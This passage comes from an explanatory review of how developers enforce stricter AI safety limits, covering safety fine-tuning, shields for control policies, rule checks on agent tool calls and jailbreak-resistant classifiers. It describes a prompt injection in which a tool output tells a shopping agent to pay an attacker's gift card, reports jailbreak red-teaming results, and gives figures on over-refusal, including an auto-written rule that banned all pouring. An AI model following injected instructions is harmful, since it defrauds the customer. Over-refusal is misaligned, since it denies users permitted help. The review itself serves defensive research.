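The adapters worked much better when a second adapter, acting as a classifier, switched them on only for requests that looked unsafe. Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. The harmful-answer score fell from 0.58 to 0.04, as low as with LoRA fine-tuning. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 51.2% to 48.7%, while LoRA lowered it to 46.0%. The adapters added less than 2% to the computing needed for each answer. A larger adapter, which copies and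 retrains the model's last two layers, kept accuracy at 50.2% but let more harmful answers through, with a score of 0.11.

These results depend on the classifier, because if it misclassifies a harmful request as safe, the model answers as it did before. A developer can replace the classifier or the adapter without changing the other, which is convenient when rules change often. But Krishna and colleagues combined at most two adapters, so it isn't clear that the approach avoids the problem that policy patches have with several rules.

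### The safety tax on reasoning models

Capability loss can be severe in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The model had scored 40.8% before it was trained to reason, so the safety training, which took ten minutes on eight chips, more than erased the gain from reasoning training.

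Huang and colleagues also trained the model on refusals with long, varied reasoning. Accuracy fell less, to 56.3%, but safety also improved less, and the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions. Two other 32-billion-parameter models showed a similar trade-off. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) even defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance.

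Later experiments suggest that much of the loss in reasoning ability came from the way Huang and colleagues trained the model. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) noticed that ordinary fine-tuning changes a reasoning model's weights in dozens of independent directions per layer, while earlier research had linked refusal to one or a few. They trained on the same kind of short refusals but used LoRA to limit the weight change to a single direction (rank 1). In models with 7 to 14 billion weights, this made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. They didn't test jailbreaks. LoRA's advantage disappeared in a model trained to follow instructions but not to reason, so the result doesn't apply to every chatbot.

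Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the loss of reasoning ability to the training examples. Developers often take the reasoning and refusals in these examples from another model, whose style differs from that of the model they want to fix. Xie and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model restate the examples in its own words before training it on them. Training on the original short refusals lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the restated ones lowered it to 48.7%. The share of safe responses was 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the restated ones. Restating helped much less with a dataset that had done less damage, raising the score from 40.7% to 44.1%. They also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals,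 which suggests that the model could already refuse and that much of a 1,000-example run was unnecessary.

Both explanations fit the distance term in the constrained problem. A rank-1 correction restricts how the weights can change. The model was already fairly likely to give answers phrased in its own words, so training on them changes the model less. PolicyAlign has the same advantage because the student trains on answers it wrote itself.

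Another approach is to remove the conflict during training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together and calculate two directions at each step: the change in weights that would most improve safety, g_s, and the one that would most improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, the method subtracts the part of g_s that points against g_r:

g_s′ = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] · g_r.

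For example, if g_r is (0, 1) and g_s is (3, −1), the safety update becomes (3, 0). The safety gain remains and the damage to reasoning disappears, at least for very small steps. Real steps are larger, so some damage can still build up.

In a model with 7 billion weights, the method raised the average score on safety tests from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The score on one coding test fell more sharply, from 39.8% to 33.7%. Sun and colleagues also retrained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and their results are the best evidence that such methods work on large models. The share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. They reported no mathematics or coding results for that model. The training took 500 steps on 1,024 chips, so fine-tuning at this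 scale is also expensive.

Over-refusal proved harder to avoid than the loss of reasoning. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and after the safety training it refused 47.7%. Sun and colleagues then added harmless examples and rewarded the model for recognising them as harmless. This reduced refusals to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate, and lowered the average score on two safety tests from 99.0% to 96.1%. Ordinary users would see a lower refusal rate because they send fewer such prompts.

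## How can a system that takes actions be held to a stricter limit as it runs?

The fine-tuning methods in the previous section score a chatbot's answers one at a time. A robot, a vehicle or a software agent takes a series of actions, and each action changes the situation it faces next. It also can't always refuse to act as a chatbot can, since stopping a car on a motorway may be the most dangerous choice. A developer facing a stricter limit can retrain the system's control policy, which is the learned function that chooses each action, or leave the policy alone and check each action it proposes. A developer who plans ahead can also train a policy whose limit can be changed while it runs.

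### A limit on total cost

Researchers usually describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s and takes an action a. The process specifies how likely each next state is, a reward r for useful behaviour and a cost c for harm or risk. "Markov" means that all of these depend on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. The aim is to find the control policy π that will

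maximise E[Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ τ.

The sums run over the time steps t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. As before, E is an average and τ is the limit. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded simulated robots for running fast between two boundaries. Each time a robot crossed a boundary or exceeded a set speed, it added to its violation total for the run. Again, τ limits only the average total across runs, so a single run can exceed it.

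Suppose a developer trains a robot's policy with a cost limit of 40, and a regulator then halves the limit to 20. During training, the penalty weight λ rose and fell until the average cost settled near 40. The finished policy is a network that takes in the state and returns an action. The limit influenced the network's weights but isn't an input, so the developer can't just enter the new one. The robot's average cost will stay near 40 until someone changes the weights or overrides its actions.

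A developer who expects the limit to change could train one policy for each likely limit and switch between them. But every extra policy needs its own training, and the regulator may choose a limit that none of them fits.

### Policies that take the limit as an input

Yao and colleagues' method, Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO), trains a single policy that takes both the state and the limit as inputs. A network trained on only a few limits may not learn how to behave at the limits in between, so CCPO adds two modules to address this.

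Versatile value estimation predicts how much reward and how much cost will follow from an action. It assumes that each prediction can be split into two parts:

Q(s, a | τ) = ψ(s, a) · z(τ).

Here ψ is a list of numbers that describes the state and action, z is a list that describes the limit, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. What the network learns about states and actions then applies to every limit, and a new limit changes only z.

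Conditioned variational inference uses these predictions to train the policy. For each of many limits, including some for which no robot has collected data, it calculates the ideal action probabilities. It uses the formula for chatbots from the previous section, with the predicted reward and cost in place of the two scores. The module solves a small optimisation problem to find λ and β for each limit, then trains one network to imitate the ideal probabilities at every limit.

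Yao and colleagues collected training data at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the policy at 13 limits from 10 to 70. They compared it with a policy that simply had the limit added to its inputs, and with a weighted blend of the two single-limit policies nearest the target. The table shows the average reward and the average amount over the limit for the ten limits without training data.

| Task | CCPO | Limit added to inputs | Blend of two policies |
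|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 699 / 0.8 | 767 / 6.3 | 699 / 5.6 |
| Car, circling | 402 / 1.5 | 331 / 12.7 | 461 / 9.1 |
| Drone, circling | 626 / 0.5 | 699 / 15.0 | 292 / 7.2 |
| Drone, running | 456 / 0.3 | 355 / 10.0 | 464 / 60.4 |
| Ant-like robot, running | 660 / 3.3 | 626 / 7.8 | 605 / 0.0 |

CCPO stayed closest to the limit in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, the blend kept to the limit almost perfectly but earned 8% less reward than CCPO. Even with blended policies trained at six limits instead of three, the blend's average excess across four tasks was still 12.5, compared with 0.7 for CCPO trained at three. Both modules contributed to CCPO's results. Without the value module, the circling drone's excess rose from 0.3 to 8.7 and its reward fell by a third.

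These averages cover very different limits. An excess of 3.3 is minor at a limit of 70 but is a third of the allowance at a limit of 10, and a developer tightening a requirement cares most about the lowest limits.

The method's error bound says less about very low limits too. With a chosen level of confidence, it guarantees that

average cost − τ ≤ K / N^β,

where N is the number of training limits, and K and β depend on the task and on how flexible z is. The proof assumes that the developer spaces the training limits evenly over an interval and that z(τ) follows a polynomial, a smooth curve, apart from random error. Between two training limits, data on either side hold the curve in place, and more training limits hold it more tightly. Beyond the end of the interval nothing does, and a polynomial can bend sharply there. If a developer prepares for limits from 20 to 60 and a regulator sets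 5, the bound no longer applies.

The policy also has to be trained with CCPO before the limit changes. A developer with an ordinary policy would have to train a new one, which takes more computing than the usual penalty method. A CCPO policy can only respond to a limit on a quantity that was measured during training, so a robot trained to limit speeding has no input for a new rule about noise.

### Keeping old safety rules during new training

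Further training can make a safe policy unsafe. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this by finding a region of weights in which every policy is provably safe and keeping the weights inside it during all later training.

The developer first labels an action unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. An algorithm then looks for the largest box around the current weights in which the policy always prefers a safe action. It can't try every combination of weights in the box, so it calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs across the whole box.

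The certificate relies on the fact that if a state has M safe actions and their probabilities add up to more than M/(M + 1), the most likely action must be safe. With two safe actions, for example, the threshold is two-thirds. If their total exceeds that, at least one of them has a probability above one-third, and every unsafe action has a probability below one-third. Training on the new task proceeds as usual, except that after each step, any weight that has left the box is moved back to the box's edge.

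Anisimov and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to cross a frozen lake of 4 by 4 squares without falling into a hole. They moved the holes and trained the agent on the new layout. All the methods they compared solved the new layout every time. On the old layout, the agent with ordinary further training completed only 10% of its attempts without an unsafe action. A common method that discourages changes to important weights raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt kept it at 100%. On an 8-by-8 lake, SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the other methods on the new layout.

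SafeAdapt preserves a policy's existing safety but doesn't increase it. If a stricter rule relabels some of the policy's usual actions as unsafe, no safe box exists around its current weights, and the algorithm stops. A developer would first have to make the policy meet the new rule some other way, and could then use SafeAdapt to keep it compliant. The method also needs a complete list of the states in which an unsafe action is possible, which is feasible on a small grid but not on a road. And because an action is labeled unsafe if it has any chance of causing harm, the method can't enforce a limit such as a 1% chance of harm.

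### Runtime shields

Runtime shields check a policy's actions without changing its weights. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to systems that learn by trial and error. In one version, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. In the other, it corrects the policy's choice afterwards. The second version suits a retrofit because it works with a policy that is already trained and has no information about the shield.

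To build a shield, the developer needs a precise safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm uses them to set up a game between the system and the environment, in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. The algorithm finds the states from which the system can stay safe forever, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of them.

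Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. At 93 litres the shield allows the valve to open, since three seconds at the highest inflow would bring the level to 99. Above 93 it doesn't, because once the valve is open nobody can prevent an overflow seconds later. The algorithm built this shield in less than a second.

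If a new rule cut the maximum to 90 litres, the same calculation would move the cut-off from 93 to 83. The developer would have to rebuild the shield but wouldn't have to change the policy.

In a driving simulation, a car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. In an underwater video game, a shield prevented all violations of two rules without lowering the score. These results are encouraging, but the agents learned with the shield in place, which isn't quite the same as retrofitting one. A finished policy hasn't learned to act under its new shield, so it may keep proposing the same blocked action and get stuck.

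### Which action should replace a blocked one?

The water-tank shield allows no risk within its model. Most real limits allow some risk, so later shields use probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, defines an action's risk as the chance of a violation within the next h steps if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Its shield allows every action whose risk is no higher than the limit.

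Suppose a delivery robot has three possible actions.

| Action | Reward | Estimated risk | Limit of 0.2 | Limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.15 | allowed | blocked |
| B | 7 | 0.08 | allowed | allowed |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | allowed | allowed |

With a limit of 0.2, the robot chooses A and earns 10. When the limit falls to 0.1, the shield has to replace A. A shield that always substitutes the least risky action selects C, which earns 2, while one that selects the most rewarding action within the limit chooses B, which earns 7. Both actions meet the limit, but C earns five points less than B in exchange for a reduction in risk that the limit doesn't require.

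When a shield blocks an unsafe action, it needs to know which safe alternative the policy would choose next. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy rank its actions so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. Many policies already calculate a score for every action, so the ranking may need no extra computation. A ranking is harder to get from a policy that outputs a single steering angle.

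*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing an action as an optimisation problem, in which the system looks for the best action for which the probability of a violation is at most a number set by the user. The user can then tighten the requirement by entering a lower number.

The robot's options depend on whether the limit applies to each action or to the average. A constrained Markov decision process limits the average, so the robot could choose A two times in seven and B the rest of the time, with an average risk of exactly 0.1 and an average reward of about 7.9. A shield with a limit of 0.1 on each action never allows A.

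Other shields set a relative limit. The one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) blocks an action if it is riskier than the safest available action by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, it would also block A and allow B. But a shield like this can't enforce a fixed limit. On an icy slope where even the safest action has a risk of 0.3, the same margin would allow actions with a risk of up to 0.4.

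Risk can build up over a journey even when every decision stays within its limit. If ten decisions each carry an 8% chance of harm, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly excludes past risk from the calculation of which actions to allow. A developer who has to meet a limit per journey would need a much lower limit per decision, or a shield that tracks accumulated risk.

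### The guarantee depends on the risk estimate

A shield compares the limit with an estimate of the risk, and the estimate can be wrong. If B's estimated risk is 0.08 but its true risk is 0.12, the shield will allow B and the robot will exceed its limit without anyone noticing.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield whose limit falls while the system is running. A simulated car had to merge into traffic that kept changing in density, speed and aggressiveness. The method forecasts how much conditions are about to change and divides this by the largest change from which the car has reliably recovered in the past. If the ratio ρ is above 1, the limit falls:

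τ = τ₀ − k · max(0, ρ − 1),

where τ₀ is the normal limit and k sets how sharply it tightens. The shield then estimates the risk of each possible action from the likelihood of a collision, the gaps to other cars and the time left before an impact. When the car's chosen action is over the limit, the shield substitutes the action with the lowest risk, which would be C in the robot example.

The shield reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. In a window starting 3,000 steps after a change in traffic, the car was in violation in 3.1% of time steps with the shield, compared with 7.0% without it. In the first 1,000 steps after a change, the best result came from combining the shield with a safety penalty in training, which lowered the figure from 6.9% to 4.4%. The car was still learning throughout, so the experiment doesn't isolate the shield's effect on a finished policy. Tomashevskiy also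 doesn't fully report how well the car did its job, so it's unknown how much choosing the least risky action affected its performance.

The paper proves only that replacing a blocked action doesn't increase the predicted risk of the next step, provided that the estimates rank actions roughly in the order of their true risk. It doesn't prove that the true risk is below the limit. Other shields have stronger guarantees but need more information. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent trained with its shield stays within a chosen limit if the developer knows the probabilities that matter for safety.

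Poor estimates also make a system less useful. Suppose the robot's risk estimates can be off by 0.03 in either direction. To be sure of meeting the limit of 0.1, the shield must treat B's risk as 0.11 and block it. Only C is left, and the reward falls from 7 to 2 solely because of the uncertainty. With better data, the shield might be able to allow B again. Kim and colleagues check their risk classifier against examples whose safety is already known, and use the results to correct its estimates. They prove that the trade-off between safety and performance improves predictably with more of these examples. In their experiments, their method led to up to 140 times fewer violations than earlier methods at the same level of performance.

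### When no safe action is left

A limit can be so low that no available action meets it. If the robot's limit fell to 0.005, the shield would have to block C as well. Strictly speaking, no shield exists in this case under *Robust Probabilistic Shielding*. In practice, the method takes the action closest to the limit and also allows others within a small margin of it. The 2018 probabilistic shield falls back on the safest action, and Tomashevskiy's car has a conservative fallback.

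All of these responses exceed the limit. They may still be the right thing to do, since a moving vehicle needs some action, but a developer who reports only that a shield is installed leaves out these cases, which matter most. The shield can log each fallback so that the developer can at least see how often the system can't comply.

A shield that looks further ahead is less likely to run out of safe actions. The water-tank shield never runs out as long as the tank starts in a safe state and the model is right. A retrofit can break the first condition. If the maximum falls from 100 litres to 90 while the tank holds 95, the system violates the new limit before it does anything. Even at 88 litres, a valve that has just opened may have to stay open long enough to push the level past 90. The operator would have to lower the level while the old limit still applies, before switching to the new shield.

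Stopping isn't always a safe fallback. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) asked a language model to write a rule to keep a simulated car from hitting anything. Its rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. A rule written by people instead adjusted the car's following, yielding and overtaking distances so that it could slow down smoothly.

### Rule checks on tool calls

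A software agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Each action is a structured request, known as a tool call, that contains the tool's name and a few values, such as $100 and the account to pay. A program can check the name and values exactly, whereas a text classifier has to judge what a sentence means.

AgentSpec is a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to test and a response. In one example, the rule runs before any bank transfer, and if the recipient isn't a verified family member, the agent has to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, run a different action or have the model reconsider. A company that wants to require approval for payments above $50 instead of $100 only has to change one number in one rule.

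Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot, using ten categories of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none in any category, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For agents that write and run code, the rules intercepted more than 90% of unsafe programs. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds and a typical task took 10 to 25 seconds, so the delay is negligible unless the rule requires a person or another model to review the action.

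Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, offer a stronger guarantee. They write the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A tool call goes ahead only if some rule permits it, it meets every requirement, no rule forbids it and the check runs without error. Missing information blocks the call. Rules can also refer to earlier events, such as by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. The facts come from the company's records, not from the model, so the agent can't get a call approved by asserting that the customer has agreed.

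In one example, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction for a shopping agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. Without LeanGuard, the agent follows it. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. It then returns the reason to the agent, which asks the customer and submits a correct call.

Sankar and colleagues tested five language models, with up to 27 billion weights, on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that went through and changed something. With it, they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent learned only that a call had been blocked, and to 70.9% when it also learned why. The second drop was not statistically significant. On a benchmark described in *Reason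 Less, Verify More* (2026), however, checks raised task success because they blocked actions that would have corrupted records the agent needed to finish its work.

LeanGuard's proof covers the policy as written in Lean, which may not be what the company meant. The Lean policy included only the parts of each company's instructions that a check on tool calls can enforce. When another language model compared the agents' conduct with the full instructions, it found violations in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and explanations. That model makes mistakes, but some of the remaining violations probably involve instructions that nobody had turned into a rule. Two of the 45 rules were also stricter than the original instructions, and they blocked 164 calls that no other rule would have stopped.

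The loss of usefulness depends heavily on what the rules forbid. In a second test, with deliberate attacks, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changing records. Success on telecoms tasks, which required no changes, stayed the same. *NOMOS* (2026), which uses a language model to turn written policies into checks, reports similar variation. Its checks lowered success on legitimate tasks by 5 percentage points in travel booking and 76 points in Slack, a workplace messaging service.

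Having a language model write the rules saves time, which helps when a new law has a deadline, but the rules need checking. OpenAI's o1 model wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87% of risky code and prevented five of eight traffic violations. However, its rules tended to protect only the files named in its examples. When given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, it wrote a rule that banned pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant. NOMOS runs automatic tests on each generated rule before using it. When its developers removed one of these tests, 2% to 14% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of task.

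Some requirements, such as a rule against "suspicious" transfers, can't be reduced to exact conditions and need judgement. A developer might ask a second language model to score the risk of each call and intervene when the score exceeds a threshold, but this again relies on unreliable risk estimates. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a gate of this kind reduced successful attacks from 45 in 949 attempts to 4, but it intervened in 78% of all calls. On office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without the gate, it lowered task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. A lighter gate intervened in only 12% of calls but significantly reduced attacks on just one of the three task types where attacks were possible.

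## How do input and output filters enforce a new rule?

Most text filters, unlike the rule checks on tool calls, learn what to block from labelled examples. The developer usually has to create these examples for a new written rule.

### From a written rule to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built filters for its chatbot, Claude. The developer first turns the rule into two lists of subjects, which together form a "constitution". For a ban on help with chemical weapons, one list contains forbidden subjects, such as obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals, and the other contains closely related subjects that are permitted, such as school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Anthropic's announcement of the method, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that Claude may provide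 a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. A filter trained without the permitted list blocks too many harmless requests.

Next, Anthropic uses a language model that it trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model writes requests on all the listed subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless requests from contractors.

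The developer then fine-tunes two classifiers on the examples. The input filter reads the request and can stop it before the chatbot answers. The output filter scores the answer as it appears, so users don't have to wait for a complete answer to pass inspection. For an answer of T tokens, its training minimises

−Σ [y · log pₜ + (1 − y) · log(1 − pₜ)],

plus a term that keeps it good at predicting text. The sum runs over the tokens from 1 to T. The label y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the filter's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the full answer will be harmful. Because every token counts, the filter learns to recognise a harmful answer early. When pₜ exceeds the cut-off, the system stops the answer there.

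If the rule changes, the developer edits the lists, generates new examples and retrains the filters. The connection between the filter and the chatbot needs testing too. In one of Anthropic's trials, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

### Choosing the cut-off

To meet its limit, the hypothetical chatbot from the first section needs a filter that stops 99 of its 100 daily violations and lets through nearly all of its 9.99 million harmless requests.

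A simple model shows how these two aims conflict. Suppose the filter's scores for violations and for harmless exchanges form bell curves of the same width, with averages about 5.6 standard deviations apart. The curves barely overlap, but there are so many harmless exchanges that the small fraction scoring like violations still matters.

| Violations stopped | Violations left per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
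|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | about 360 |
| 99% | 1 | about 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 57,000 |

Lowering the cut-off to catch 99% of violations instead of 95% prevents four more violations a day and blocks about 4,600 more harmless requests. Going from 99% to 99.9% prevents at most one more violation a day and blocks another 52,000 harmless requests. Real scores are less regular than in this example, and attackers look for violations that score low.

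In their 2026 experiments, Anthropic's researchers set each filter's cut-off at the score where it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the filter withstood attacks. Using the same refusal rate makes different filters easy to compare. A developer with a legal limit on violations would instead have to set the cut-off to meet that limit, then accept the resulting over-refusal or build a better filter.

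### The first version, in 2025

Anthropic tested an early prototype by paying people to attack it, a practice known as red teaming. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 active participants didn't find one. But the prototype was expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests.

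An updated version was more practical. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant.

Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week. On the last two days, four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who passed at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the test. In some ways the test favoured the attackers, since a program graded their results immediately and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. A company running a live service could watch for repeated attempts and update its filters.

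Cutting successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% is about a twentyfold reduction. The same reduction would still leave the hypothetical chatbot with about five violations a day. The number could be lower, because the test used only deliberate attacks, and some of the chatbot's violations would come from people who weren't trying to evade anything.

### Whole exchanges, probes and a second stage

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in the first version, whose two filters judged the request and the answer separately. Attackers could disguise each so that the harm was visible only in the two together. The researchers replaced the two filters with one classifier that judges the answer in the context of the request as the answer is generated. Red teamers then found serious weaknesses at less than half the earlier rate, but the new classifier needed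 50% more computation than its predecessor.

Filters can use two stages to reduce computation. The first stage uses little computation to check every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. The first stage can have a low threshold for flagging exchanges because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe. It reuses the internal activity that the chatbot produces anyway while it writes:

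p = σ(w · ψ + b).

Here ψ is a long list of numbers recording that activity, w and b are values set in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. For a chatbot with 27 billion weights, the probe takes roughly 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. Adding a probe requires access to the chatbot's internal activity, so a business that only rents a model through an online interface couldn't add its own.

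Many harmful answers begin harmlessly, and the training method for the 2025 output filter penalises a low score on those early tokens. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe differently, giving each token a weight proportional to e^z, where z is the probe's score before σ converts it. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless with little penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens to keep a single odd word from triggering the filter.

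The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines its score with that of a separate classifier:

final score = 0.55 · (probe's score) + 0.45 · (classifier's score).

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the best probe by itself had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, though the researchers note that their method may understate this.

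In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one serious weakness in the final system and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four serious weaknesses in that many attempts, so the improvement is encouraging but could be partly luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

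### Reconciling the cost figures

The paper and Anthropic's announcement seem to give conflicting figures for how much computing the final system adds. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in computing and an overhead of 3.5%, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1%.

The figures have different baselines. The fortyfold reduction is relative to the compute-intensive single classifier that checks whole exchanges. The 3.5% is a share of the previous generation's overhead, and the 1% is a share of the computing needed to run the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues had measured that overhead at 23.7% of the chatbot's computing, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which fits "roughly 1%". The third column below applies the same conversion to each system.

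| System | Cost relative to previous generation | Approximate added computing | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 23.7% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

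The conversion is approximate because the same filter adds a smaller percentage of overhead to a large model than to a small one. Anthropic calculated its 1% figure for Claude Opus 4, a large model.

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the newer paper reports that the previous generation refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The 0.38% came from a small sample and a different version of the filter. The 0.05% comes from real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the month ending 1 January 2026. The filter ran as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without affecting what users saw.

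For the hypothetical chatbot, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.38% of the 9.99 million harmless requests turns away about 38,000 a day. At 0.073% the number is about 7,300, and at 0.05% it is about 5,000. Even at the lowest rate, a filter that stops 99 violations blocks about 50 harmless requests for each violation it prevents. That rate still meets the first section's suggested standard that a filter should turn away no more harmless requests than the 10,000 forbidden ones the chatbot receives.

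A filter for another rule may not work as well. Few ordinary conversations are close to weapons chemistry, but far more harmless ones resemble violations of a rule about self-harm or financial advice, so a filter for such a rule would probably have to block more harmless conversations or miss more violations. False positives can also affect some groups of users more than others, which an average rate doesn't show. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which would mostly affect scientists and students.

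### Filters that read the rule

A conventional filter infers a rule from labelled examples, so changing the rule requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a filter that instead takes a written policy from the developer along with the text to check. The filter reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. OpenAI released it that October as two open-weight models with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. This method resembles putting the rule in the chatbot's own prompt, except that a separate model judges the text and doesn't also have to be helpful to the user.

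OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Changing a policy is faster than retraining a classifier. A developer can also tighten such a filter by rewriting a sentence of the policy, although the effect is harder to predict than when moving a numerical cut-off.

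In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger open-weight model gave the right verdict on every policy in only 46.3% of cases when it had to apply several policies at once. The smaller one scored 43.6%, Safety Reasoner 52.2% and GPT-5 43.2%. The test is strict, since one wrong verdict makes the whole case count as wrong. On an older set of moderation examples, both open-weight models had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines the share of violations that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and recommends considering one for complex risks.

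*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) applies the written rule through a debate between language models. The system splits the policy documents into short passages and retrieves the three most relevant to the exchange. One model argues that the chatbot's answer breaks the policy, and another defends the answer. After two rounds, a third model judges the answer and gives it two scores from 1 to 3, one for how far it breaks the rules and one for how much practical harm it could enable. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and anything lower means safe. A developer who needed a stricter filter could also block borderline answers. The same model can fill all three roles, and any capable model works.

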